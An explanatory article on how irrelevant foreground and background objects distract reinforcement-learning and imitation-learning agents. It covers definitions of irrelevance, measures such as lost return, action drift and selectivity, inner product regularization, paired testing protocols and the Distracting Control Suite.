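# How task-irrelevant objects in the foreground and background distract reinforcement-learning agents

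## What it means for an agent to be distracted by an object

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. Nobody shows it the right action. When the observation is a camera image, most of the picture is usually irrelevant to the task, and the agent has to learn which parts matter from the reward alone. An agent is distracted when its actions change with something in the picture that should not affect them.

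In a simple example, a simulated arm stands at a table with a red ball within reach and a blue cube somewhere else in view, and it earns reward for bringing its hand to the ball. The observation is an image of, say, 84 by 84 pixels in three colours, or 21,168 numbers. The action is a handful of numbers, one torque for each joint. A neural network computes the action from the observation. Its first part, the encoder, compresses the image into a short vector, which has 50 numbers in *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021). Further layers turn the vector into torques. The mapping from observation to action is the policy, and training adjusts it to raise the return, the total reward that the agent collects in one episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish).

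The cube doesn't affect the reward, and a person steering the arm by joystick would soon stop noticing it. But a trained policy may send different torques when the cube turns green or slides ten centimetres to the left, and the hand may then miss the ball. The same problem arises outside the laboratory. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car, which must track the road and the traffic lights but doesn't need the positions of leaves on nearby trees.

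### When an object is irrelevant

Divide the description of the scene at one moment into two parts. The task part, $x$, holds the joint angles, the joint speeds and the position of the ball. The remainder, $z$, holds the position and colour of the cube, the pattern on the wall and so on. The remainder is irrelevant if two equations hold for every action $a$:

$$P(x' \mid x, z, a) = P(x' \mid x, a), \qquad R(x, z, a) = R(x, a).$$

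Here $x'$ is the task part one step later, $P$ is a probability and $R$ is the reward. The condition means that knowing the cube's position does not improve predictions of the arm, the ball or the reward.

It follows that an optimal policy can ignore $z$, and the argument is short. Let $Q$ be the best return still obtainable after taking a given action in a given state. It obeys the Bellman equation: $Q$ equals the reward now plus the best $Q$ available in the next state, averaged over the possible next states and multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Try a $Q$ that does not contain $z$ at all:

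$$Q(x, a) = R(x, a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\, \max_{a'} Q(x', a').$$

Under the two conditions, $z$ does not appear on the right-hand side either, so this $Q$ solves the full equation. When rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, this is the only solution, so the best action depends only on $x$.

The conditions allow $z$ to do anything else, including respond to the agent. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight and startles a bird outside. The bird reacts to the action but has no effect on the light. The paper sorts the contents of a scene into four groups by whether actions influence them and whether they affect the reward. The curtain meets both criteria, the bird only the first, the weather only the second, and a distant plane neither. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) still builds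 a network's internal representation from these four groups.

The weather violates the second equation because it affects the reward (a sunny day brings more light), but the best action is still to open the curtain, whatever the weather. A traffic light is also outside the driver's control and affects the reward, but the driver should not ignore it. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent can safely ignore an uncontrollable influence only if it adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does.

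Some of the theory uses a narrower definition that covers only exogenous distractors, which neither the agent's actions nor the task-relevant part of the environment can affect. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent walking through a park while ducks swim on a pond and people pass in the background. A bird that the agent startles is not exogenous, and neither is a cube that the robot's hand can nudge. *DMC-VB* (2024), which applies this scheme to robots, classes objects that the gripper can interact with as part of the task, and the background and other control-irrelevant objects as exogenous. A useless cube within the gripper's reach therefore doesn't clearly fit either category. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) uses a moving background that is entirely predictable from the agent's previous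 action and the time elapsed. This background is irrelevant under the two equations, but a method that identifies distractors by their independence from the agent's actions would not identify it as a distractor.

*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a broader definition, in which a variable is policy irrelevant if some optimal policy takes the same action whatever value the variable has. This comes closest to the ordinary meaning of a distractor, an object or image region whose presence, position and appearance do not change the correct action. The two equations imply policy irrelevance, but the converse is false. Jong and Stone construct a small example in which an agent can act optimally without the variable but cannot learn to do so. Two moves lead to places that differ only in the ignored variable. An agent that treats these places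 as the same picks the move with the larger immediate reward, and so misses the larger reward that follows the other move.

Whether an object is irrelevant also depends on the task, and sometimes on the stage of the task. If the instruction to the arm changes to "touch the cube", the ball becomes the distractor. In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (1999), Dietterich stated a condition much like the one above for a simulated taxi, where the passenger's destination matters only after the taxi has collected the passenger. His method splits the task into subtasks. By dropping variables wherever this condition and four related ones allowed, he cut the number of values the method requires from 14,000 to 632, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning, which treats the task as a whole.

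### Objects that block the path or hide the target

If the cube stands between the hand and the ball, the hand stops when it hits the cube, so the motion of the arm depends on $z$ and the first equation no longer holds. The correct action is to move the hand around the cube. A good policy therefore takes the cube into account, and a change in its torques when the cube appears is not a sign of distraction.

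Occlusion is harder to classify. If the cube sits between the camera and the ball, out of the arm's way, both equations still hold because the physics and the reward are unchanged. But the equations don't cover whether the image reveals $x$. Efroni and colleagues make this a separate condition, the block assumption, under which two different states can never produce the same image. When the ball is behind the cube, many ball positions produce the same image, and the agent must rely on memory or guess. A fall in return then reflects both distraction and lost information, and no training objective can recover from a single frame what the camera did not record. *CF-JEPA* (2026), a method that separates what the agent controls from what it does not, works well for background pixels and noise but cannot deal with occlusion of the task itself.

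### How distractors differ

An object is in the background if it stands behind the task scene, where it never covers anything the agent needs to see. It is in the foreground if it stands among the task objects or nearer the camera than they are, whether or not it covers them. For example, a poster on the wall behind the arm is in the background, while the cube beside the ball and a cube close to the camera are both in the foreground. Stone and colleagues use background distractors, projecting videos onto the skybox, the distant surface that encloses a simulated scene. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) scatters extra objects at random through manipulation scenes. A foreground object that covers nothing makes a cleaner test than one that covers task objects, because the agent still has all the information it needs, but the experimenter has to make sure the arm cannot bump into it.

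Appearance includes colour, shape and brightness, but above all resemblance to the target or the agent. The clutter in *Gaze on the Prize* resembles the task objects in shape and colour. *AD3* (2024) instead distinguishes distractors that look nothing like the agent, such as videos of driving cars, from those that share its body shape. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) includes the second kind by playing recordings of a similar robot behind the real one, on the grounds that realistic scenes contain look-alikes the agent does not control, such as other cars on a road. A red apple that resembles the target may draw the hand to the wrong place, while a second arm on a screen may corrupt the agent's estimate of its own arm's posture.

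A distractor can also be still or moving, and there can be one or many. *Visual Bias in Simulated Users* (2026) tests agents on pointing and tracking with still and moving distractors of varied brightness. Many experiments change several properties at once. A video background, for example, adds new colours, shapes and motion, so a drop in return shows that the background matters but not which property caused the drop.

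### Slower learning and broken policies

Distractors that are present during training can slow learning or stop it. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) added coloured circles, redrawn at random at every step, to the background of a game in which the agent catches falling fruit. One encoder, which learned by predicting the agent's actions, failed to capture the fruit accurately, and agents using incomplete encoders like this one did worse than they had against a clean background. Distractors that appear only after training don't affect learning, but they may make the trained policy perform worse. The choice of training and test scenes determines which of these effects an experiment measures.

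| Training scenes | Test scenes | What a low return points to |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | The task is hard for this agent even without distractors |
| Clean | With distractors | The finished policy responds to things it should ignore |
| With distractors | With the same distractors | The distractors impaired learning |
| With distractors | With new distractors | Impaired learning, failure to carry over to new distractors, or both |

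Stone and colleagues report distractors at test only and distractors throughout as separate experiments, but some studies do not separate the two. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue that most earlier studies of one family of methods tested only on new distractors, and so confused robustness to noise with generalization. Their own image experiments cover 84 combinations of task and noise with familiar distractors and 56 with new ones.

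*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) defines the ideal for a finished robot policy as a conditional independence, which in the notation above is $P(a \mid x, z) = P(a \mid x)$. This means that once the task part is fixed, the remainder has no influence on the action. This condition is not enough on its own, because a policy that always outputs the same torque also satisfies it. Luo and colleagues therefore define perfect denoising for the encoder with two requirements, that images with the same task part give the same vector and that images with different task parts give different ones. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026), which studies robot policies that copy demonstrations instead of learning from reward, measures a similar idea with selectivity, which is how much the action changes when a task object moves, divided by how much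 it changes when a distractor moves.

### Why reward alone can leave the dependence in place

If the cube happened to stand ten centimetres to the left of the ball in every training episode, "go to the ball" and "go ten centimetres to the right of the cube" would earn the same return. The two policies would behave differently only if someone moved the cube relative to the ball.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, built a general model of this failure. They keep the underlying task fixed and change only how its state turns into an observation:

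$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

The function $f$ produces the useful features, which are the same in every level of a game. The function $g_\theta$ produces decorative features, such as textures and backgrounds, which change with the level $\theta$. The function $h$ combines the two into one observation. The decorative features also depend on the state $s$, so within a single level they carry information about progress. Observational overfitting occurs when a policy relies on these features and is then run on a level where $g_\theta$ is different.

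A linear example shows how little the reward does to prevent this. The observation combines 100 useful numbers with 1,000 decorative ones, and the policy multiplies them all by a matrix. Within a level, each set is a fixed linear transformation of the same state, so the policy can recover the state from the useful numbers, the decorative numbers, or any weighted mixture of the two. Every mixture gives the same actions and the same reward. In a new level, the transformation that produces the decorative numbers changes, and any weight the policy gave them causes errors. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot remove the unwanted component when the weights start from random values. In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative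 features, so quadrupling that number about doubled the gap.

Researchers trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* and rewarded them for moving right. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the score and timer display in the corner. The display changes as the level advances, but it has no effect on what Sonic should do next. Agents that saw only the display still reached the full training reward of 5,000. Covering the display with a black rectangle during training raised mean reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one standard network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains of about a tenth are modest, but they exceed the standard deviation between runs, which was 40. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which the rectangle did not cover.

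An agent can also fail when an object it has learned to rely on disappears. In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle follows the ball almost perfectly. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an agent that reached the maximum score but, when the opponent was hidden, moved its own paddle the wrong way and missed. The opponent is not a pure distractor, since it hits the ball back, but once the ball is on its way, where the agent should meet it depends on the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) finds similar shortcuts across reinforcement learning and notes that common defences, such as randomising the training scenes, do not stop agents from failing when irrelevant cues disappear.

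The network's design can affect how much an agent memorises decorative features, even when the reward is the same. Song and colleagues gave three image networks only decorative features, so they could do well only by memorising each level. The smallest network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. A second, with more elaborate connections between its layers, could memorise 2 but not 5. The largest could not memorise even 2, so extra capacity did not lead to more memorising here. On ordinary tests with new levels, the order was reversed and the largest network did best. One limit of these experiments is that the useful and decorative features always occupied fixed, separate parts of the observation. This setup represents a scoreboard or a backdrop fairly well, but it poorly represents a cube that could appear anywhere on the table.

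An object can also distract an agent without a spurious correlation. An arm trained in scenes without a cube cannot have learned any correlation with it, but a cube added later can still disturb the arm. In a linear policy, this happens because a weight on an input that stays at zero throughout training receives no gradient, so it keeps its random initial value and shifts the action once the input becomes non-zero. An image encoder is not exactly analogous because it reuses its weights across the whole image, but the reward likewise does not constrain its response to colours or shapes that never appeared in training.

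## Measuring distraction by moving one object at a time

The reward does not determine how an agent responds to unfamiliar objects, so experimenters have to measure the response directly. The basic tool is a pair of scenes with the same task and starting state that differ only in the distractor. The blue cube is present in one scene and absent from the other, or it appears in both at different places. Researchers then compare returns, actions, or the agent's responses to different objects, though each comparison can mislead when used alone.

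### Lost return

The most direct measure is the share of its return that the agent loses when the distractor is present:

$$L = \frac{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{dist}}}{G_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $G$ is the mean return, or the success rate, over many pairs. An agent whose return falls from 900 to 600 has lost a third of its return. The formula is only meaningful when the clean return is well above zero, because an agent that already fails in the clean scene can't do much worse and would look robust.

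*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by testing only tasks on which the policy succeeded in at least 12 of 20 clean runs. The policy, GR00T N1.5, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, and it learned by imitation. It met this threshold on 4 of 16 simulated household tasks. Two other VLAs succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 clean runs, so the team did not test them further.

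The study varied lighting, camera angle, image sharpness and the robot's starting position rather than objects, but its pairing would work the same way for a cube. Although turning the camera by up to two degrees left the success rate unchanged, 8 of the 80 pairs ended differently, with four successes becoming failures and four failures becoming successes. The net loss is the difference between these two counts, so a paired test should report both. Some outcomes may have changed only because the policy was already close to failing, since a small early difference can grow over a long task.

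The drop in success rate also doesn't show how far the robot got before failing. A larger camera turn and a mild blur each lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points, but 36% of the failures under blur happened before the robot had completed the first stage of the task, compared with 19% of those under the camera turn.

### Change in action

A cheaper measure needs no new episodes. The experimenter takes states from recorded runs, renders each one with and without the distractor, and compares the actions that the policy chooses:

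$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert \pi(o_t^{\text{dist}}) - \pi(o_t^{\text{clean}}) \big\rVert.$$

The two observations $o_t$ show the same moment $t$ in the two scenes, $\pi$ is the policy, and the bars denote the length of the difference. Each action component first needs rescaling by its normal spread, or components with large units will dominate the difference.

In *It's Not Just More Demos*, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) call this quantity action drift. They computed it for two simulated imitation policies under 22 visual changes, including distractor objects, new lighting and a cloth under the task objects. Changes that moved the actions more also tended to cause more failures, with a rank correlation between drift and failure rate of 0.95 for stacking cubes and 0.88 for passing a cube between two arms. Drift is therefore a good way to find a single policy's weak points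 before running it, but the result doesn't show that drift can rank different policies.

Many reinforcement-learning agents output a probability for each possible action, so a divergence between two distributions replaces the distance. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. Across the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, changing only the background theme gave a mean divergence of 0.25 for a standard agent. Training on altered images reduced it to 0.19. Also penalizing differences between the agent's outputs for original and altered images, and selecting the alteration automatically, reduced it to 0.16.

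A policy can change its actions and still succeed. For example, the arm may pass the cube on the other side, or wobble and then correct itself. D'urso and colleagues note that a large drift in actions may be a switch to another valid action, and that a small drift may not reveal errors that build up over an episode. If the policy samples its actions, it must also draw the same random numbers in both scenes, or the measure will include noise from the sampling.

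A more serious problem is that $D$ is zero for a policy that ignores everything. Something close to this happens in practice. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) swapped the requested object with another one and left the instruction unchanged. Five of six VLAs then closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood during training. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. Moving an irrelevant cube would probably not reveal this fault, because the fault is in how the policy responds to the target.

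Attention maps are a poor substitute for measuring actions here. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the attention linking an object's name to image regions followed the object to its new location, but the arm still usually went to the old one.

In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the problem inside imitation policies. They compared the networks' internal activations in clean and cluttered scenes while the robot was placing an object in a container. In one policy, trained on images with pasted-in distractors, the activations hardly changed (a cosine distance of 0.0011), but the policy placed only 66.3% of the objects it had picked up and lifted. In another, the activations changed about eleven times as much, and the policy placed 100%. This second policy had the advantage of a cropped picture of the target, and its activations differed more clearly between containers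 on the left and on the right.

### Selectivity

Selectivity corrects for general insensitivity by moving the task objects as well:

$$S = \frac{\text{mean change in action when a task object moves}}{\text{mean change in action when a distractor moves}}.$$

The task-relevant and irrelevant objects must be moved the same distance. In *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, Christie, Qiu and colleagues move each object one centimetre in the plane of the table and record how far the commanded gripper position shifts. A selectivity of 1 means that the policy responds as strongly to moving a banana as to moving the cube it is supposed to stack.

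Selectivity is a ratio, so it does not show the size of either response. A policy that barely reacts to anything can have the same selectivity as a good one. Selectivity also does not measure direction, so a policy that moves the hand away from a displaced target can score as high as one that moves the hand toward it. A one-centimetre shift tests only the local response, which may not predict the response when an object changes colour or appears where there was none. A target may matter only at some stages, so the average should cover the states in which it does.

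### How inner product regularization works

Christie and colleagues use selectivity to check an imitation-learning method meant to make a policy ignore the same things in similar situations. The policy's input is a state vector, a list of numbers that includes the position of every object, rather than images.

Let the state have $n$ numbers and the action $m$, with $n$ larger than $m$. The policy's Jacobian $J$ is a table of slopes with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where each entry gives the rate at which one component of the action changes with one component of the state. A small change $\Delta$ in the state therefore changes the action by about $J\Delta$. To measure the size of that response, the designer picks a matrix $M$ that weights the components of the action (usually the identity matrix, which weights them equally). The squared size is

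$$(J\Delta)^{\top} M (J\Delta) = \Delta^{\top} (J^{\top} M J)\, \Delta = \Delta^{\top} A \Delta, \qquad A = J^{\top} M J.$$

So $A$ measures how strongly the policy responds to any small change in the state. The designer must choose a positive definite $M$, so that every non-zero change in action has a positive size. Then $\Delta^{\top} A \Delta$ is zero only when $J\Delta$ is zero. The changes $\Delta$ that satisfy this form the null space of $A$, and to a first approximation they are exactly the ones that leave the action unchanged. Since $J$ has only $m$ rows, the null space has at least $n - m$ dimensions. With 16 state numbers and 4 action numbers, the state can change slightly in at least 12 independent directions without affecting the action.

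Every such policy thus ignores a great deal, but it may ignore different things in different states. Take an invented case with two state numbers, the position of the ball and the position of the cube, and a single action number. In one state the slopes are $(1, 0.2)$, and in a similar state they are $(1, -0.2)$. With $M = 1$, the two matrices and their average are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \bar{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}.$$

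Each eigenvalue of these matrices is the squared response to a change of unit length along its eigenvector. $A_1$ and $A_2$ each have an eigenvalue of zero, and in both cases the eigenvector is a combined movement of ball and cube, but the two directions differ. The average has eigenvalues 1 and 0.04. The smaller eigenvalue is not zero because no direction gives zero response in both states. In this symmetrical case, training can reduce it to zero by bringing both cube slopes to zero without changing the ball slopes.

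The same reasoning holds for any number of states. $\Delta^{\top} \bar{A} \Delta$ is an average of terms that cannot be negative, so it is zero only if every term is zero, and the null space of the average contains only the changes that all the states ignore. The method sorts the eigenvalues of $\bar{A}$ from largest to smallest, leaves the first $m$ free, and adds a penalty on the rest to the imitation objective:

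$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda_{m+1} + \dots + \lambda_n}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n}.$$

Without the denominator, the policy could lower the penalty by responding less to everything. Training treats the denominator as a constant, so inflating the large eigenvalues doesn't help either.

Averaging over all states would be wrong for many tasks. For example, a robot stacking one block on another can ignore the lower block until it has picked up the upper one. The method therefore groups each state with the seven others in the training batch where the set of directions the policy responds to is most similar. It recomputes these groups at every training step. If the policy outputs a distribution of actions, the method replaces $A$ with the Fisher information, which measures how quickly that distribution changes with the state.

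The penalty discourages responses that differ between states, so it can miss a distraction that has the same effect in every state. If both states in the example had slopes of $(1, 0.2)$, the penalty would be zero from the start, even though the policy responds to the cube. Training on the demonstrations would have to correct a policy that always steers by the cube.

### What the method achieved

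In a simulated task where a point moves to a goal, the experimenters added irrelevant numbers to the point's state. As the state grew from 8 numbers to 32, the final error rose from 0.5 to 7.4 for plain imitation and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the regularized policy. In a harder version, the irrelevant numbers correlated with the goal at 0.9 during training but were uncorrelated with it at test. Regularization cut the error from 7.0 to 3.2, so it reduced the policy's dependence on the irrelevant numbers but did not remove it.

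The obvious alternative is a norm penalty, which penalises the overall size of $J$. Christie and colleagues tested two such penalties, one using the Frobenius norm (based on the sum of the squared slopes) and the other using the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values). Both did worse than plain imitation in this simulation, whatever the number of irrelevant dimensions, because they weaken the response to the goal as well as to the noise.

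On a real robot arm, the team compared three policies on closing a coffee maker, stacking two cubes and pushing a pot, with 20 trials for each policy, task and condition. The distractors were an apple, an orange and a banana. Without the fruit, plain imitation succeeded in 73.3% of trials and the regularized policy in 75.0%. With all three fruits present, plain imitation fell to 18.3% and the regularized policy to 56.7%.

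| Task | Training | Response to task objects | Response to distractors | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close coffee maker | Plain imitation | 2.193 | 0.305 | 7.2 |
| | Nuclear norm | 0.636 | 0.094 | 6.8 |
| | Inner product | 2.072 | 0.247 | 8.4 |
| Stack cubes | Plain imitation | 1.272 | 0.249 | 5.1 |
| | Nuclear norm | 0.490 | 0.094 | 5.2 |
| | Inner product | 1.378 | 0.212 | 6.5 |
| Push pot | Plain imitation | 1.978 | 0.259 | 7.6 |
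| | Nuclear norm | 2.292 | 0.479 | 4.8 |
| | Inner product | 1.712 | 0.211 | 8.1 |

The regularized policy was the most selective on every task, at 6.5 to 8.4 compared with 5.1 to 7.6 for plain imitation. But selectivity isn't enough to judge a policy without the other measures. On the stacking task, the policy with the nuclear-norm penalty was slightly more selective than plain imitation, yet it never stacked the cubes. It also responded least to the fruit, so it would have ranked best of the three on that measure alone.

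Success tripled even though the response to distractors fell by only 15 to 19%. Small reductions may add up over a whole movement, or the one-centimetre test may fail to detect much of what the penalty changes. The policies for the fruit scenes had the fruit's coordinates in their input during training, so the 18.3% reflects impaired learning, not just a trained policy's response to unfamiliar objects. The method has not yet been tested on pixels. The arm's vision system had already separated and located the objects, and even with the resulting short lists of numbers as input, regularization made training about five times slower.

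### A protocol for testing one object

A good test starts both scenes of a pair from the same state and gives the policy the same random seed. *RoboCasa-Shift* checked this and found that, without a shared seed, its policy produced different action sequences even under identical conditions. The gain in precision follows from the variance of a difference:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y).$$

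If the same starting states are hard in both scenes, the covariance is positive and the difference is less noisy. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that with no correlation, a paired comparison is as good as an unpaired one. Pairing is also practical on physical robots. For example, *Mulligan* (2026) scores every policy in a round on the same initial states.

The experimenter can then cross position with appearance, so that every object appears at every place. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested VLAs under pairs of visual and physical changes and found strong interactions, so testing each property separately may not be enough. *Distracted Robot* (2025) points out that lighting can affect objects of different appearance differently. Because an object looks bigger when it moves towards the camera, the experimenter can shrink it to cover the same number of pixels, or vary size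 as a third factor. Moving the target a little in each combination also helps to catch policies that have stopped responding to anything.

The irrelevant object must not get in the robot's way, because physical obstruction can easily be mistaken for visual distraction. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), a simulated robot had to push an object beside a mirror, and in two of three arrangements it failed all five attempts. Covering the place where the object met its reflection with a matte patch did not help. Switching off collisions between the robot and the mirror raised success to five out of five in both arrangements, so the main problem there was the mirror physically blocking the robot, not the reflection.

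If the distractor covers part of a task object, the test also needs a neutral patch that covers the same area but has no interesting colour or shape. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) covered parts of the image to see which ones the agent used, and found that blurred patches introduced artefacts of their own. Patches cut from an average of many frames worked better.

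All of this describes one trained policy, and a second training run may give a policy with different weaknesses. With $r$ training runs, $K$ scenes for each and $N$ episodes in each scene, *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives the variance of the overall mean as

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scene}}}{rK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{rKN}.$$

Suppose each of 5 training runs is tested on 20 scenes, with 10 episodes per scene. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent would divide the variance between runs by 1,000 instead of by 5. Chavan and colleagues report 600 simulated trials for each result, but these come from three training runs. D'urso and colleagues also used three runs, and they decline to claim statistical significance for that reason. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two network designs in a grid world. It trains both on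 the same 30 seeds and separately estimates how much of the variation comes from the seed, the map and chance during evaluation.

Confidence intervals should follow the same structure. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the results and records how much the mean varies. Here it should resample whole training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) resamples runs within each task and finds that an interval for a single task needs many more runs than one for a whole benchmark. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default and Student's $t$ interval where the data suit it. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) is much stricter and calls for at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment, which is more than most robot studies can run.

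The exact McNemar test, which *Mulligan* uses, is a simple way to compare success or failure on one trained policy, and it works on small samples. It counts only the pairs whose outcomes differ. Under mild blur in *RoboCasa-Shift*, 22 pairs went from success to failure and 7 from failure to success. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

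### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent reaches for a red ball and earns a mean return of 900 in the clean scene (all numbers here are invented). The experimenter adds either a grey box or a red toy that resembles the ball, and puts it either on a shelf behind the table or on the table, where it doesn't block anything from view.

| Mean return (invented) | Grey box | Red toy |
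|---|---|---|
| Background (shelf) | 880 | 840 |
| Foreground (table) | 820 | 600 |

Moving the grey box from shelf to table lowers the agent's score by 60 points, and moving the red toy lowers it by 240. The average effect of position is therefore $(60 + 240)/2 = 150$. Replacing the box with the toy lowers the score by 40 points on the shelf and 220 on the table, so the average effect of appearance is $(40 + 220)/2 = 130$. The interaction is the difference between the two position effects, $240 - 60 = 180$, which equals the difference between the two appearance effects, $220 - 40 = 180$.

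An experimenter who varied one property at a time would add the loss from the box on the shelf (20), the extra loss from position (60) and the extra loss from appearance (40), and predict a loss of 120 for the toy on the table. The actual loss is 300. The remaining 180 comes from combining a look-alike object with a position within the task scene.

Suppose the table shows averages over five training runs, and the interactions in the individual runs were 90, 260, 150, 230 and 170. The mean is 180, the standard deviation is 67, and the standard error is $67/\sqrt{5} = 30$. For five runs, Student's $t$ gives a 95% interval of $180 \pm 2.78 \times 30$, or about 97 to 263. The interaction is clearly above zero, but its size is quite uncertain.

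Finally, the experimenter moves the toy towards the camera until it covers half the ball, and the return drops to 550. A neutral patch of the same size in the same place gives 700. Hiding the ball therefore accounts for 200 points of the 350-point total loss, and the toy itself accounts for the other 150. This split assumes that the patch isn't itself a distraction, which the experimenter can check by placing it where it covers nothing. If the return is then 890, the patch lowers the return by only about 10 points, too little to change the result.

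## Video backgrounds and changed colours in the Distracting Control Suite

Many experiments on distraction alter the whole scene instead of placing one object at a time. The Distracting Control Suite takes a standard set of simulated control tasks, puts video behind them, recolours the bodies and moves the camera. The agents that Stone and colleagues tested on it in 2021 are now out of date, but researchers still use this kind of test.

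### The tasks and how the suite changes them

The tasks come from the *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a collection of physics-based control problems. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns on every task range from 0 to 1,000 and researchers can average them across tasks.

Stone and colleagues used six tasks from *dm_control* (2020). In ball-in-cup, the agent swings a cup to catch a tethered ball and earns 1 for every step the ball stays inside. In cart-pole swing-up, it pushes a cart to raise a hanging pole and balance it. In the reacher task, a two-link arm must touch a randomly placed target. In the finger task, a finger must keep a hinged body spinning. The walker, a two-legged figure, earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. The cheetah, a two-legged runner, earns its speed divided by 10 metres per second, up to a maximum of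 1, so a return of 500 means an average speed of about 5 metres per second.

In the original tasks, the lighting and background never change, and every change in the image is relevant to the task. Stone and colleagues point out that such tasks can't show whether an agent can ignore irrelevant changes. They kept the physics the same and changed the images in three ways, each with a difficulty scale from 0 to 1.

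The backgrounds are clips from DAVIS 2017, a dataset for research on separating moving objects from the rest of a video. At the start of each episode, the software picks a random clip and a random frame. In the static setting, the background stays on that frame. In the dynamic setting, the clip plays forwards or backwards and reverses at either end, so there are no sudden cuts. The difficulty depends on how many clips the software can choose from, up to 60, though only one is visible at a time.

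The red, green and blue values of every body, each on a scale from 0 to 1, shift by a random amount of up to $\beta$. In the dynamic setting, they then drift in small random steps but stay within $\beta$ of their original values. The camera's viewing angle changes by up to $90\beta$ degrees, and its distance ranges from $1 - 0.5\beta$ to $1 + 1.5\beta$ times the original. When $\beta$ is 0.2, the camera can swing and roll by up to 18 degrees and be 0.9 to 1.3 times its original distance away.

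### The agents and random cropping

Stone and colleagues compared two reinforcement-learning methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and QT-Opt. Both learn to estimate $Q$, the return that can follow an action. SAC also trains a separate policy network, called the actor, to output actions with high $Q$. QT-Opt has no actor, so it searches for a good action at every step by sampling candidates and concentrating on those with the highest $Q$. All the agents used the same encoder design, with four convolutional layers.

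Each method ran in three versions: plain, with one random crop of each image (a technique called RAD), and with an average over two random crops (DrQ). For QT-Opt, the team wrote the training target $y$ and the loss as

$$y = r + \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V\big(f(s', v_k)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = \Big(y - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} Q\big(f(s, v_m), a\big)\Big)^2.$$

Here $f$ crops an image at a random offset $v$, $V$ is the estimated return from the next image $s'$ onwards, and $r$ is the reward. RAD corresponds to $K = M = 1$ and DrQ to $K = M = 2$. Because a crop shifts everything together, the agent learns to give slightly shifted images the same value. Cropping does not change colours or replace the background, so it does not directly train the agent to handle either change.

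In scenes without distractions, the agents scored much higher when trained with random cropping. After 500,000 training steps, with five runs per task, SAC averaged 265 and QT-Opt averaged 372 without cropping. With one random crop, they averaged 836 and 820, and with two crops, 808 and 801.

### Distractions that appear only at test time

In one experiment, Stone and colleagues trained agents in clean scenes and then added one kind of distraction at a time. The best agents lost half their score at a colour scale of 0.6, at a camera scale of 0.2, and at a background weight below 0.1. The background weight is the strength of the video in a blend with the original sky:

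$$\text{pixel} = \beta \cdot \text{video} + (1 - \beta) \cdot \text{sky}.$$

At a weight of 0.1, the video is only faintly visible over the normal sky, and no background value can change by more than a tenth of its full range. A body colour at a scale of 0.6 can change by six times as much. The two scales are not directly comparable, because the background usually fills much more of the image than the body does. Still, a barely visible change halved the score when it covered a large area.

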